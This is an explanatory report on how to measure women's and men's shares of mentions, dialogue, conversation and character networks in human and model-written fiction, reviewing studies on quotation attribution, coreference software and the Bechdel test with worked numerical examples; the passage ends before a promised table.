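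In practice, some of Ben's mentions may still be counted as male, because Anna might use his name when she visits and the villagers might call him "he". If 5 of his 40 mentions are of this kind and the software fails to connect them with "I", it will treat him as two characters, a man with 5 mentions and a genderless narrator with 35. The female share of mentions is then 60 / 65, or 92%, which looks more believable than 100% but is almost as wrong. The error can also inflate the male share, so that a novel in which a woman describes the men around her looks like a novel about men because she isn't counted.

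First-person novels are too common to ignore. In *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen*, Wang (2026) analysed 150 British and American novels published between 1771 and 1930, 43 of which have a first-person narrator. Underwood and colleagues report leaving such narrators out of their study. Following their rule makes a new audit easier to compare with theirs, but the result describes only the other characters, so it would omit the main character of a romance told by its heroine.

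The alternative is to look for the narrator's gender elsewhere in the text. A passage from *Jane Eyre* that Underwood used to test GPT-4 includes the words "When I was a little girl". A human reader can tell Jane's gender from that phrase alone, but a count of names and pronouns would include the two women she overhears in the passage and miss Jane herself. Each narrator requires only one decision, so a person can do this by hand even for several hundred stories. The auditor can then assign every "I" in the narration to that gender, and every "I" inside quotation marks to whoever is speaking. *Frankenstein* requires three decisions, because the explorer Walton, Victor Frankenstein and the monster each narrate a part. If the text gives no evidence, the narrator stays unassigned. A generated story may come with a prompt or outline that specifies the narrator's gender, but readers never see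 it, so it isn't evidence of portrayed gender.

Adding narrators back in can overstate their importance. Dr Watson narrates most of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and a sentence such as "I saw Holmes smile" counts as a mention and a verb for Watson although it is about Holmes, so it makes sense to publish the share both with and without narrators. For Ben's version of the chapter, the mention share is 60% with him and 100% without him, and a gap that large is a reason not to rely on either figure alone. With a large set of stories, the auditor can also report first-person and third-person stories separately.

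### What the measures find in human novels

Underwood and colleagues ran the largest test of description share, using BookNLP on 104,000 works of fiction, most published between 1780 and 2007. They divided the number of words describing women by the number describing women or men, leaving out characters of unknown gender. Women's share fell from the mid-nineteenth century to the 1960s and began to recover around 1970. In the slightly smaller collection that Underwood and Bamman describe, women's share was generally 40% or more in the nineteenth century and about 30% at its low point in the 1950s and 1960s.

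In books by men, women had on average only a quarter to a third of the character-space, while books by women came much closer to an equal division. This gap was stable for two centuries. Between about 1850 and 1950, however, women went from writing almost half of the fiction in the collection to barely a quarter, which must have lowered women's overall share of character-space. A rough calculation suggests that this shift explains less than half of the measured decline of about ten points. If women get 45% of the space in books by women and 30% in books by men, a fall in women's authorship from a half to a quarter lowers their overall share from 37.5% to about 34%. Women's share also fell slightly among books by women and among books by men.

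There are good reasons to believe the trend. It also appears in a separate collection of about 10,000 novels that are more prominent and mainly American, and Underwood and Bamman report that dialogue and head counts show the same decline to different degrees. The software makes errors, but they could produce the pattern only if they changed over time in a particular way.

*Robust Quantification of Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature* (2022) finds a larger gap in older fiction. It applies three measures of how prevalent characters are to books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and on all three the male share stays between 75% and 80% from 1800 to 1950. The university's announcement, USC Viterbi's *AI study finds that males are represented four times more than females* (2022), gives this as four males for every female. Women's share would then be 20–25%, well below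 Underwood and Bamman's 30–40%, and would not show the decline they found. The two studies use different books and different measures, and either could explain the discrepancy. Underwood and Bamman's result seems more reliable on the trend, since they reproduced it in a second collection. Still, a difference of ten points or more between two studies of the same period is a reason not to treat any single figure as the share for human fiction.

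The best-known figures for recent novels are counts of characters. Eve Kraicer and Andrew Piper of McGill University analysed 1,330 novels published between 2001 and 2015, which had 26,400 characters, or about 20 per novel. The sample included bestsellers, prize winners and novels from several popular genres. According to the McGill Reporter, the university's newspaper, they found close to two men for every woman, although protagonists were almost evenly split.

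Those two findings are consistent, and they show why a head count and a text share can differ. Suppose the protagonist gets 40% of the mentions in every novel, half of the protagonists are women, and two-thirds of the remaining mentions go to men and one-third to women. The average female share of mentions is then 0.5 × 40% + 60% / 3, or 40%, even though women are about a third of the supporting cast. But the share would be 60% in a novel with a female protagonist and 20% in a novel with a male one. A single story, however long, is therefore very little evidence of a model's habits.

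Kraicer and Piper disagree with Underwood and colleagues about whether an author's gender matters. Kraicer told the McGill Reporter that it had little effect on the two-to-one ratio. Women novelists may include as many male characters as men do but give their female characters more text. That would reconcile a head count with a share of description, though differences in period and genre could also explain the disagreement. In a research summary, Stuhler (2024) agrees with Underwood and colleagues that authorship matters, and attributes the prevalence of male characters at least partly to the large number of male authors. Stuhler also says that the imbalance largely persists in this century.

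In a study published in July 2026, Wang divided the 150 novels into 35,434 windows of about 500 words, used BookNLP to count the mentions of female and male characters in each, and assigned each window to the gender with more mentions. Men led in 22,197 windows and women in 12,831. The other 406 were tied or had too few mentions. Women led in 37% of the windows that had a leader.

This rule is harsher than the window share defined above because the gender with fewer mentions gets nothing. If every window of a novel had 11 mentions of men and 9 of women, the mention share would be 45%, but women would lead in none of the windows. The rule has this effect in Wang's own data, where about a quarter of the third-person pronouns in the male-led windows are female. It suited Wang's purpose of collecting passages about men to study the kinds of masculinity in them. Even for that purpose it had a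 drawback, which Wang acknowledges, because fathers, suitors and husbands often appear in passages where women have more mentions. For an audit, the mention counts inside each window are more useful than the label.

### Pictures and text in the same books

Illustrated children's books allow a direct comparison between being seen and being written about. In *What We Teach About Race and Gender*, Adukia, Eble and colleagues (2021) used software to analyze the pictures and text of a century of award-winning children's books. For the text, they counted pronouns, gendered words such as "queen" and "nephew", characters' first names and the names of famous people. They assigned a gender to each first name using United States birth-name records. Cameron, for example, counted as male because only about 9% of the Camerons in the records were female. This method doesn't involve identifying which words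 refer to the same character, so it takes less work than measuring mention share, but it misses a heroine who appears only as "the doctor".

The female share of these words was between 35% and 45% in every collection except the one librarians chose for its focus on girls and women, where it was 56%. In that collection, the software classified 70% of the faces in the pictures as female. Across the books generally, females were also more likely to appear in pictures than in the text. IZA's *What we teach children about race and gender*, a summary of the later version of the study, reports that the female share of gendered words and names rose from about 25% to near parity over the century, but was still lower than the female share in pictures.

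Adukia and colleagues suggest that authors or illustrators may add female characters to the pictures as a token gesture, without giving them an important part in the story. This is plausible, because an illustrator can add three girls to a classroom without changing the text. However, the researchers trained their gender classifier on photographs, and 84% of the faces in a sample from the books were drawings, so misclassified faces could account for some of the gap.

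Whichever explanation is right, the results rule out a simple conversion between screen time and text share. In the films of 2015, women had about 36% of the screen time that went to either gender. A generated novel in which women have 36% of the mentions does not necessarily match those films, because women's share of the screen time can differ from their share of the text even when the story is the same.

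## Counting who speaks, and to whom, in prose

Speaking time is easier to carry over from film to prose than screen time, because dialogue consists of words in both. Film researchers can measure dialogue from the screenplay alone. A screenplay prints the speaker's name above every speech, so they can count the words under each name and add them up by gender.

### Line counts from screenplays

Anderson and Daniels (2016), in *Film Dialogue*, counted the words that female and male characters speak in about 2,000 films. They started from 8,000 screenplays found online and matched the characters to the actors who played them. According to American University Library's *New infographics break down gender in screenplays*, men had a strong majority of the dialogue in more than 75% of the scripts, and only eight scripts had speaking roles only for women.

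A woman had the most dialogue in 22% of the films and the second most in 34%. Women had at least two of the three largest speaking parts in 18%. Even in romantic comedies, men had 58% of the words on average. In *Pretty Woman* and *10 Things I Hate About You*, a woman speaks more than anyone else, but men have 52% of the dialogue because most of the supporting characters are male. The main character doesn't always speak the most. In *Mulan*, the dragon Mushu has 50% more words than the heroine.

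Anderson and Daniels matched only characters who speak at least 100 words, because film databases label minor parts poorly. Their count therefore puts *Schindler's List* at 100% male, when the true figure would be about 99.5%. The threshold changes little in a feature film, but in a generated story of 7,000 words it could remove most of the supporting cast.

A script also differs from the finished film. Directors cut lines, add characters and sometimes cast an actor whose gender differs from the scripted character's. Anderson and Daniels expect errors for individual films but think the overall pattern is sound. An audit of generated novels avoids this problem, since the auditor counts the same text that people read.

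### Speech share by words and by turns

One version of speech share counts the words inside quotation marks, and the other counts turns. A turn is everything a character says before another character speaks, so "'Wait,' said Ben, 'the tide's going out'" is a single turn.

speech share by words = words spoken_F / (words spoken_F + words spoken_M)

speech share by turns = turns_F / (turns_F + turns_M)

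Suppose that in the next chapter of Anna and Ben's story, Anna has 10 turns of 30 words and Ben has 20 turns of 15 words. Ben addresses half of his turns to Anna and half to the harbour pilot, whose gender the text never gives. The pilot answers with 10 turns of 6 words. Anna and Ben each speak 300 words, so the female share is 50% by words, but it is 10 / 30, or 33%, by turns. The pilot's speech goes into a separate unassigned share, which is 9% of all words and 25% of all turns.

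The share by words is closer to film speaking time, because a longer speech takes longer to say. The share by turns shows how often characters of each gender speak, which can reveal a different imbalance. If a female scientist explains the plot in one 500-word speech and men have all the other lines in the chapter, women and men could still have equal shares of the spoken words.

Neither version includes speech that the narrator summarises. *Improving Quotation Attribution with Fictional Character Embeddings* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an exchange from *Pride and Prejudice* in which the narrator summarises Mrs Bennet's plea that her husband call on their new neighbour, but quotes his answer, "'Tis an etiquette I despise". He gets five words for this part of the argument and she gets none, although she probably said more. If a model tends to quote its male characters and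 summarise its female ones, the speech share will show an imbalance, but not whether the women were silent or paraphrased.

Speech can also blend into the narration. In "Anna shook her head. She was not going out in that boat, not for anyone", the second sentence could be what Anna said or only what she thought. Literary critics call this free indirect style. It has no quotation marks, so a count of quoted dialogue leaves it out.

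A film's voice-over adds to its speaking time, but if an auditor counted a novel's narration as speech, a first-person narrator would account for most of the total. The simplest rule is to count only what narrators say aloud in a scene. Auditors also need a rule for a character who tells a story that lasts several chapters, as the monster does in *Frankenstein*, because that one turn could be longer than the rest of the dialogue combined.

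### Working out who is speaking

A screenplay names the speaker of each speech, but in a novel the person counting often has to infer who is speaking. *The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus* (Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst, 2022) gives the first piece of dialogue in *Pride and Prejudice* as an example. The speaker is called "his lady", and a reader has to work out that she is the wife of the man she is addressing. Her name does not appear until the second chapter.

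Quotation attribution software breaks the problem into steps. Given "'The tide's going out,' she said", it does the following:

1. It finds the quotation, mostly by looking for quotation marks. This is not quite trivial, because quotation marks can also enclose titles or words that nobody is saying aloud.
2. It links the quotation to a mention of the speaker, in this case "she".
3. It links that mention to a character, in this case Anna. This is coreference resolution, which has errors of its own.

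The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus contains 22 English novels with 35,978 quotations. Two literature students labelled the speaker of every quotation in each book, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. They also sorted the quotations into three types. Explicit quotations are tagged with the speaker's name ("said Anna"), anaphoric quotations are tagged with a pronoun or description ("she said" or "said the visitor"), and implicit quotations have no tag. About 33% of the quotations are explicit, 29% anaphoric and 37% implicit, but the mix varies greatly between books. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 84% are explicit, compared with 12% in Dostoevsky's *The Gambler*.

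Some early systems applied handwritten rules in order. The first rule looks for a speech verb next to a name or pronoun. If there is none, later rules use weaker clues. For example, if the previous speaker asked "Are you sure, Anna?", the next speaker is probably Anna. The last rule assumes that two people are taking turns and assigns an untagged quotation to whoever spoke two quotations earlier.

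This system identified the right speaker for about 62% of the quotations in the corpus, and BookNLP, which uses a neural network, did so for 63%. Most of the errors come from quotations that do not name the speaker. *Improving Automatic Quotation Attribution in Literary Novels* (Vishnubhotla, Rudzicz and colleagues, 2023) trained an improved version of BookNLP on some of the novels and tested it on the others. It was right for 97% of the quotations that name the speaker but only 53% of the rest.

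Language models have since done much better. Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, gave Llama 3 a long passage with numbered quotations and a list of the characters' names, and asked it to name the speaker of each quotation in order. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, was right 90.6% of the time on the original 22 novels and 88.5% on six added to the corpus later.

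These novels are classics, so the model might have memorised who says what. To test this, the researchers replaced a speaker's name in a passage with one that does not occur in the book, and checked whether the model answered from the altered text or from memory. Overall, the model was not significantly more accurate on books it had memorised better. The researchers also labelled a novel published after the model's training data ends. The larger version of Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, made three mistakes in its 1,442 quotations. But the improved BookNLP reached 98.5% on the same book, compared with less than 80% on the older novels, so the new novel's dialogue must be unusually easy to attribute.

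The best recent result comes from a much smaller model that Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) trained in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*. It reads about 2,000 tokens at a time and scores every quotation in the passage against every mention of a character, while earlier systems of this kind handled one quotation at a time. The table compares its accuracy on the 22 novels with that of two older systems.

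| System | Explicit | Anaphoric | Implicit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved BookNLP | 98.6% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 94.9% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 89.8% |
| 2026 model | 99.3% | 95.5% | 89.3% | 94.5% |

Once other software has found the mentions, the 2026 model needs less than half a second per novel, while Llama 3 took 7 to 47 minutes. That difference matters to an auditor with thousands of generated novels. Llama 3 is now an old model, and the strongest current models would probably score higher but cost more to run.

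All the figures in the table come from favourable conditions. The researchers supplied a correct list of each novel's characters and scored only the more prominent ones. Nearly half of the 655 characters who speak in the corpus have ten or fewer quotations. Without a list, on the openings of 90 other books, the 2026 model scored 77.5 out of 100 on a measure of how well software groups quotations by speaker, and the standard BookNLP scored 68.1. These scores aren't directly comparable with the percentages in the table, but they indicate substantial error.

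None of these tests used model-written stories. Speakers may be easier to identify in generated novels if the dialogue is tagged as clearly as it apparently is in that recent novel. A system like Wan and Chen's, which keeps a record of the characters as it writes, could supply the list of names. An auditor should still hand-label the speakers in a sample of the generated stories, because accuracy on Jane Austen is weak evidence of accuracy on a language model's science-fiction novel.

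### How attribution errors change a gender share

Many attribution errors don't affect the gender share at all. If the software gives Anna's line to her sister, both characters are wrong but the female total is right. Only errors that cross from one gender to the other matter. Let s be the true female share of the words, a_F the proportion of women's words that the software assigns to a woman, and a_M the proportion of men's words that it assigns to a man. Then

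measured share = s × a_F + (1 − s) × (1 − a_M)

Suppose women speak 40% of the words in a set of stories, and 10% of each gender's words end up with the other gender. The measured share is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42%. Equal error rates therefore pull the result towards 50% and make an imbalance look smaller than it is. If 15% of women's words go to men but only 5% of men's words go to women, the measured share is 37%, and the imbalance looks larger. An auditor who has checked a sample by hand can estimate both rates and reverse the calculation:

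s = (measured share − (1 − a_M)) / (a_F + a_M − 1)

The rates are probably unequal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined the software's errors in 2023 and found that the most common was merging characters who share a surname. Older novels often refer to a woman by her father's or husband's surname with a title, and to the man by the surname alone. The software then treats "Miss Woodhouse" and "Woodhouse" as one person. If it labels that person male, it counts Emma Woodhouse's lines as her father's. Stories that use first names will have fewer such errors, but a generated family saga or period romance could have many.

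Language models have shown a gender gap on a related task. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models quotations from real people and asked who had written them. All the models were more accurate for white authors, especially white men, even though the researchers matched the groups for fame. This is only an analogy, because those models had to recall the author, whereas the speaker in a story usually appears in the text. But the published accuracy figures for identifying speakers in novels combine women and men, so they cannot rule out a similar gap.

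Errors can also come in long runs. Anna and Ben take turns in their conversation, and the narrator might name the speaker only at the start. If the software swaps the first two speakers and then assumes that they alternate, it will attribute every line to the wrong person. It will credit Anna with Ben's 150 words from that conversation, and Ben with her 300 plus the 150 he says to the pilot. The female share of words will fall from 50% to 25%, but the female share of turns will stay at 33% because Anna and Ben each have ten turns in the conversation.

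Counting only explicit quotations would avoid most of these errors, but it could miss some characters' speech. For example, the narrator might write "said Ben" after each of Ben's lines and leave Anna's replies untagged, since it is obvious who is answering. None of Anna's lines would then be counted. It's better to attribute every quotation, accept some errors and measure them.

### Who is spoken to

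A speech share does not show whom characters are talking to. Women could have half the dialogue in a novel and never speak to one another. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Khan, Griffiths and colleagues, 2026) examines this in 38 film screenplays. Two students labelled the speaker and addressee of about 4,600 lines, and software then guessed the characters' genders from their first names. The percentages below cover 2,532 of these lines, probably because the software could not assign a gender to every name.

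| Speaker and addressee | All scenes | Scenes with at least as many women as men speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Man to man | 40.2% | 1.6% |
| Man to woman | 26.7% | 41.2% |
| Woman to man | 26.3% | 44.6% |
| Woman to woman | 6.7% | 12.7% |

Across all scenes, characters address the other gender more often than chance would predict. Men address another man in 60% of their lines, and women address a man in 80% of theirs. If the speaker's gender made no difference, both figures would be about 67%. This difference is why Khan and colleagues' statistical test finds a strong link between the speaker's gender and the addressee's. They interpret the figures as a strong tendency for men to talk to men, but such lines are common in the table mainly because men speak two-thirds of all the lines.

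In scenes with at least as many women as men, women still mostly address men, but 54% of all lines are addressed to women. The figures therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that men remain the main targets of speech in these scenes. The group also includes scenes with one woman and one man, where the woman can only address the man. Only 19 of the group's 1,205 lines go from one man to another, which suggests that most of the scenes have a single man. A fairer test would use only scenes with at least two women and two men, so that every combination is possible.

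Overall, men spoke 677 lines to women, and women spoke 667 to men. We would expect similar counts if people usually answer when someone speaks to them. Individual films varied more. In an average scene, men spoke a quarter of the lines between women and men in *Red Riding Hood* and 62% in *Logan*.

The study also found that in scenes with four or more speakers, the person addressed replied directly to the speaker after 66% of lines between a woman and a man, and after 50.5% of lines between two people of the same gender. A third person joined in more often after same-gender lines. Khan and colleagues suggest that this pattern helps to keep men at the centre of group conversations. But the evidence comes from 27 scenes whose characters were on average 64% male, so it is hard to tell from them whether the pattern reflects how men talk to men or how people of the same gender talk in general.

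To build the same table for a novel, software has to identify the addressee as well as the speaker, which is hard when more than two people are present. The counts also depend more on how "addressee" is defined. Khan's annotators looked for the specific character each line addresses. The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus counts everyone the speaker seems to believe can hear, so a woman's remark to her father at the dinner table also counts as addressed to any sister sitting there. Under the second definition, far more speech in the same book would count as speech between women.

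In the chapter with Anna, Ben and the pilot, the female speech share by words is 50%, but no women speak to each other because Anna is the only character portrayed as a woman.

### The Bechdel test

The Bechdel test is a minimal version of the speaker and addressee table. It comes from a 1985 comic strip by Alison Bechdel, in which a character will only watch a film if it has at least two women who talk to each other about something other than a man. To pass, a film needs at least one conversation in the table's woman-to-woman row that isn't about a man.

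Kagan, Chesney and Fire (2019), in *Using Data Science to Understand the Film Industry's Gender Gap*, report that 100 of the 151 films from 2018 that they examined (66%) pass the Bechdel test, compared with 51% of films from 1980. They also note that a single line of dialogue is enough to pass, that the women can be crude stereotypes, and that some films that critics consider feminist fail. Anderson and Daniels started counting words partly because readers had objected to their earlier use of the test, pointing out that a film may have a good reason to fail, such as a historical setting.

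Length is a further problem for novels. Suppose each conversation in a story has a 2% chance of meeting the conditions, independently of the others. The chance that a story with n conversations passes is

P(pass) = 1 − 0.98^n

The chance of passing is 18% for a story with 10 conversations and 98% for a novel with 200. Each conversation is equally unlikely to pass in both, but the novel has many more of them. An auditor who compared a model's short stories with its novels could wrongly conclude that the model treats women better when it writes at length. Pass rates are therefore only comparable between stories of similar length.

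A graded score avoids this. Garcia, Weber and Garimella (2013), in *Gender Asymmetries in Reality and Fiction*, calculated one for each gender:

B_F = conversations between women with no reference to men / all conversations

B_M = conversations between men with no reference to women / all conversations

If a generated novel has 200 conversations, of which 60 are between men who never mention a woman and 4 are between women who never mention a man, B_M is 30% and B_F is 2%. The novel passes the Bechdel test easily, but the scores show the imbalance. Across the 213 film scripts scored, the median B_M was seven percentage points higher than the median B_F. The first *Star Wars* film has a B_M of 16.3% and a B_F of zero.

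These scores combine how often people of the same gender talk to each other with what they talk about. Dividing by the number of conversations between women, instead of by all conversations, isolates what they talk about. In the example, if women have 8 conversations with each other, half of them contain no reference to men. Garcia and colleagues did not use this ratio for single films because a film has too few such conversations. A large batch of stories from one model would have enough.

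Judging the topic is the hardest part to automate. Garcia and colleagues detected references to men using lists of names and words such as "him", so a conversation about repairing a boat before a brother gets home counts as referring to a man. This is stricter than the original test, in which the women may mention a man as long as they also talk about something else. In a check on Twitter conversations between women, 80% of those the software marked as referring to men really did. Volunteers who rate films on the test online often disagree about which characters qualify and what counts as a conversation.

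Other researchers have predicted whether a film passes the test without judging each conversation. Agarwal, Zheng and colleagues (2015), in *Key Female Characters in Film Have More to Talk About Besides Men*, trained software on screenplays. According to Kagan and colleagues, it did better with information about who interacts with whom than with information about the language. Kagan and colleagues then built a classifier from the subtitles of thousands of films, and it was correct for 94% of the 200 films it was most confident about. Such a classifier can estimate how many films pass, but it relies on patterns that usually accompany a pass, such as women in central roles. Those patterns could differ in generated novels, so it would need new training data.

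The test has also been tried on books. Pial, Salim and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Film Adaptation through Narrative Alignment*, matched novels with the scripts of their film versions and measured whether each script kept a larger share of the women's dialogue that doesn't mention men than of the dialogue overall. They predicted that a film would pass the test if its script did so. The prediction was right for 17 of 26 films, while guessing "pass" every time would have been right for 13. This weak result is unsurprising because the measure depends on how much of this dialogue the scriptwriter kept, not on how much the novel had, so a script that keeps a novel's only two such lines scores well.

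The Bechdel test's name has spread to audits that don't involve conversation. Imani Finkley, lead author of a study of animal stories written by AI, told the University of Washington (2026) that the team thought of its method as almost "a kind of Bechdel test". The study looks at the gender that models give to talking animals, so it shares only the original test's aim of a quick diagnosis.

### Networks of characters in model-written stories

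In a character network, each character is a point, and a line joins any two characters who interact. Kagan and colleagues built such networks for 15,540 films. Of the groups of three characters who were all connected to one another, 40.74% were all men and 3.57% were all women. The gap is partly due to films having more men than women. If a third of characters were women and groups formed at random, about 30% of groups would be all men and 4% all women. The films had a larger share of all-male groups than this, and about the same share of all-female groups.

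The software linked two characters in these film networks when their names appeared in the subtitles within a few seconds of each other, so a link doesn't necessarily mean they spoke to each other. Two men who discuss an absent woman by name can give her a link, just as village rumours gave Anna a place in windows where she wasn't present.

Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, applied a similar method to about 1,000 science-fiction stories from four models, all versions of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, and 168 older ones by human writers. They divided each story into about 100 short passages and linked two characters if both names appeared in the same passage. Other software then labelled each link as positive or negative, based on the emotional tone of the passages the two characters shared.

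The main measure was density, the proportion of possible links that exist. With n characters and m links, it is

density = 2m / (n(n − 1))

The average density was between 0.34 and 0.47 for the four models and 0.18 for the human writers. In a story with ten characters, which has 45 possible pairs, this means 15 to 21 linked pairs compared with about 8. The links in the models' stories were mostly positive, while the human stories had slightly more negative links than positive ones. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, so some of the difference may be due to comparing old fiction with modern fiction.

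Nonaka and Perry report no results by gender. Their software guessed whether each character was female or male, from titles such as "Mrs" and lists of first names, but only to avoid merging a woman and a man into one character. Keeping those guesses and comparing the links between women with the links between men would take little extra work. However, the high density of links would make the comparison hard to interpret. If a model puts most of its characters in the same scenes, most of the women will be linked even if they never speak to each other, and only the dialogue can show whether they do.

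## Identifying characters and their gender across a long story

Text share and speech share both depend on coreference resolution. In a novel, one wrong link between "the captain" and a character's name can change the gender assigned to hundreds of mentions, whereas an error by GD-IQ on one face track doesn't affect the next scene.

### Following one character through the software

Suppose a generated novel has a heroine named Marisol Reyes. The narrator calls her "Captain Reyes", "Marisol", "the captain" and "she". Her brother Tomás serves on the same ship, and the crew sometimes call him "Reyes" too.

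The software first looks for mentions of characters, few of which are names. In *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature*, Bamman, Lewke and Mansoor (2019) labelled the mentions in about 2,000 words from each of 100 works of fiction, and found that 54% were pronouns and 12% were names. In *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, Bourgois and Poibeau (2025) labelled three complete French novels, where 75% of mentions were pronouns and 13% were names. Their software found mentions with an F1 score of at least 0.92. This step shouldn't get much harder as a story grows, because software can recognise "she" as a mention without working out which character it refers to.

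Next, the software groups the mentions by scoring each one against earlier mentions and linking it to the most likely match. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the story's length, so Bourgois and Poibeau's program looks back at most 30 mentions for a pronoun and 300 for a name or noun phrase. That is usually enough, since 95% of pronouns come within seven mentions of the last reference to the same character. The program chose a correct earlier mention 88% of the time.

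The third step joins groups that use different names for the same character. This gets harder as the story gets longer. If Marisol leaves in chapter 5 and returns in chapter 30, her earlier mentions may be outside the range the software searches, and it may treat her as a new character. In the French novels, 1% of names and noun phrases came more than 1,700 mentions after the previous reference to the same character. The software could also merge two characters who share a surname, such as Marisol and her brother, if the text calls both of them "Reyes".

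Bourgois and Poibeau reduce both errors with evidence from individual passages. If nearby mentions of "Marisol" and "Captain Reyes" consistently refer to the same person, their program joins the two names throughout the book. A phrase such as "Marisol and Tomás" is evidence of two people, so the program keeps those names separate. In texts of more than 20,000 tokens, this raised one standard accuracy score by five to ten points.

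A list of characters also helps. *BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) links the names in a book to such a list, then links pronouns and descriptions to those names in windows of 1,500 words. In one window of *Pride and Prejudice*, it could not link "his sister" to Georgiana Darcy because the window never names her. A second pass over ten windows at a time made the link. *Computational Representations of Character Significance in Novels* (2026) uses a language model to match BookNLP's groups to a list of characters, but notes that in a first-person novel a group may contain no name to match.

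Finally, the software looks for signs of gender in each group and gives the whole group the majority gender. Suppose Marisol has 600 mentions and Tomás has 400, and nobody else appears. The female share of mentions should be 60%. If the software merges them, most of the pronouns in the combined group are "she", and the share becomes 100%. If it splits Marisol into two women, the female share of mentions stays at 60%, but the female share of characters rises from 50% to 67%.

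Grouping errors also affect speech share. Michel and colleagues found that for 2% of the quotations in the novels they studied, faulty groups left no mention of the true speaker for the attribution software to choose.

### Accuracy from three sentences to a whole book

Coreference software works well on very short stories. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked models to continue a story about a talking animal in up to three sentences. They used a coreference program called FastCoref to find the pronouns that refer to the animal. When they compared the resulting gender labels with their own for 200 stories, the mean F1 score was 0.95. They still reviewed by hand the stories that the software had labelled as neutral or as having no pronoun for the animal.

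Those stories have one main character, whose species the prompt specifies, so they are weak evidence about a novel with a large cast. Martinelli and colleagues tested several programs on *Animal Farm*, *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice*, after people had labelled every mention of the characters. They ran each program on the whole books and on the same books cut into pieces of 1,500 tokens. The table also includes Bourgois and Poibeau's results for French fiction, although their short and long texts come from different books.

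| Program | Short texts | Whole books |
|---|---|---|
| BookNLP | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| Longdoc, trained on novels | 77.1 | 67.0 |
| Maverick, trained on novels | 82.2 | 61.0 |
| Bourgois and Poibeau's program | 79.6 | 65.2 |

All the programs score lower on whole books, and the one that does best on short pieces doesn't do best on books. The French scores are inflated because the researchers gave the program the correct mentions. Its score on the three novels fell to 59.0 when it had to find the mentions itself. BookNLP's scores may be unfairly low, since its training data includes places and vehicles as well as people, while the test counts only characters.

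Each score is the average of three measures, which long books affect very differently. MUC checks the links between mentions. B³ checks, for each mention, what share of its group refers to the same character and what share of that character's mentions the group includes. CEAF matches each group to at most one real character, so it penalises surplus groups.

Suppose one wrong link merges two characters with 500 mentions each. Of the 999 links in the merged group, 998 are right, so MUC is almost perfect. But for every mention, half of the group belongs to the other character, so B³ precision is 50%. On the French novels, MUC was 97 and B³ was 52. An auditor should pay more attention to B³, because a mention gets its gender from its group.

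Perfect scores aren't a realistic target, because people disagree about the labels too. When two people labelled the same samples from the French novels, their agreement on the combined measure was 86.4. They differed over long chains of mentions and over plurals, such as whether "they" meant the same set of people each time.

More recent tests show that long texts are still difficult for some programs. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, compared ten systems on 27 collections of text in 19 languages, including long literary works. The best system scored 77.1 on average. On one French literary collection, three systems produced chains of mentions that stretched over much more text than the hand-labelled ones, which suggests that they merged different characters. Most of the others, including the overall winner,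 produced much shorter chains, which suggests that they split single characters into several. The winner remained accurate as chains got longer, but the accuracy of another system with a good overall score fell by about 15 points.

*NovelCR* (Tong and Wang, 2025) likewise reports a large gap between software and people on English and Chinese novels. The most useful test material for generated stories of a few chapters may be the collection that Van Cranenburgh, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *GOLEMcoref*. It contains complete stories of 500 to 17,000 words in seven languages, with the characters labelled.

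### Assigning a gender to each character

Many of these grouping errors don't affect the gender labels. Bourgois and Poibeau tested three ways of labelling the gender of about 62,000 mentions in 31 French texts. The first used only signs of gender in the mention itself, such as pronouns, titles and gendered nouns. The second added a database of first names, and the third used coreference to give every mention in a group that group's majority gender. Recall here is the percentage of mentions of women, or of men, that get the right label.

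| Method | Women: precision / recall | Men: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in the mention | 98.9% / 46.7% | 99.8% / 37.0% |
| Adding first names | 98.8% / 47.4% | 99.8% / 38.4% |
| Adding coreference | 90.4% / 93.4% | 95.4% / 91.6% |

When the text gives a sign of a character's gender, software almost always interprets it correctly, unlike the face classifier that Mazières and colleagues checked. But more than half of the mentions have no such sign, so the software must infer gender from other mentions of the same character. Linking these mentions, known as coreference resolution, roughly doubles recall but also produces more wrong labels.

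The 31 texts average only 18,000 tokens, and the researchers don't report gender results separately for the three novels. But the novels contain more than half of the collection's mentions, so they probably influenced these figures heavily. English marks gender less often than French, where articles and adjectives often show it, so an English audit may depend even more on coreference.

An older version of BookNLP did less well. Underwood and colleagues report 94.7% precision and 83.1% recall for women, and 91.3% precision and 85.7% recall for men. At these rates, the software applied about 88 female labels for every 100 women and 94 male labels for every 100 men. A true female share of 40% would have been measured as about 38%, a small error compared with the long-term changes the study examined.

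**Names and titles.** "Mr" and "Lady" indicate a character's gender, but "Captain" and "Doctor" do not. First names are less reliable than gendered titles because their usual gender varies between countries. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in the United States, so a story set in both countries may need two labels for the same name. A database built from one country's records will mislabel some characters from elsewhere and leave others unlabelled. It also won't cover the invented names common in fantasy.

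Names also added little in the French study, raising recall by about one percentage point. It makes sense to use them only for characters without pronouns or other clear signs, and to report how many labels depend on a name alone.

**Pronoun counts.** The simplest rule gives each character the gender of the more frequent pronoun. The threshold rule that Bamman and colleagues applied to fan-written pages is more cautious. It treats the character's underlying proportion of feminine pronouns as an unknown number θ, and starts with a Beta(5, 5) distribution, which favours neither gender. After counting the pronouns, the distribution becomes

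θ ~ Beta(5 + number of "she", 5 + number of "he")

The rule labels the character female if the probability that θ is above 0.5 exceeds 95%, and male if the probability that θ is below 0.5 exceeds 95%. Otherwise the character gets no label. The table shows the results of both rules for four characters.

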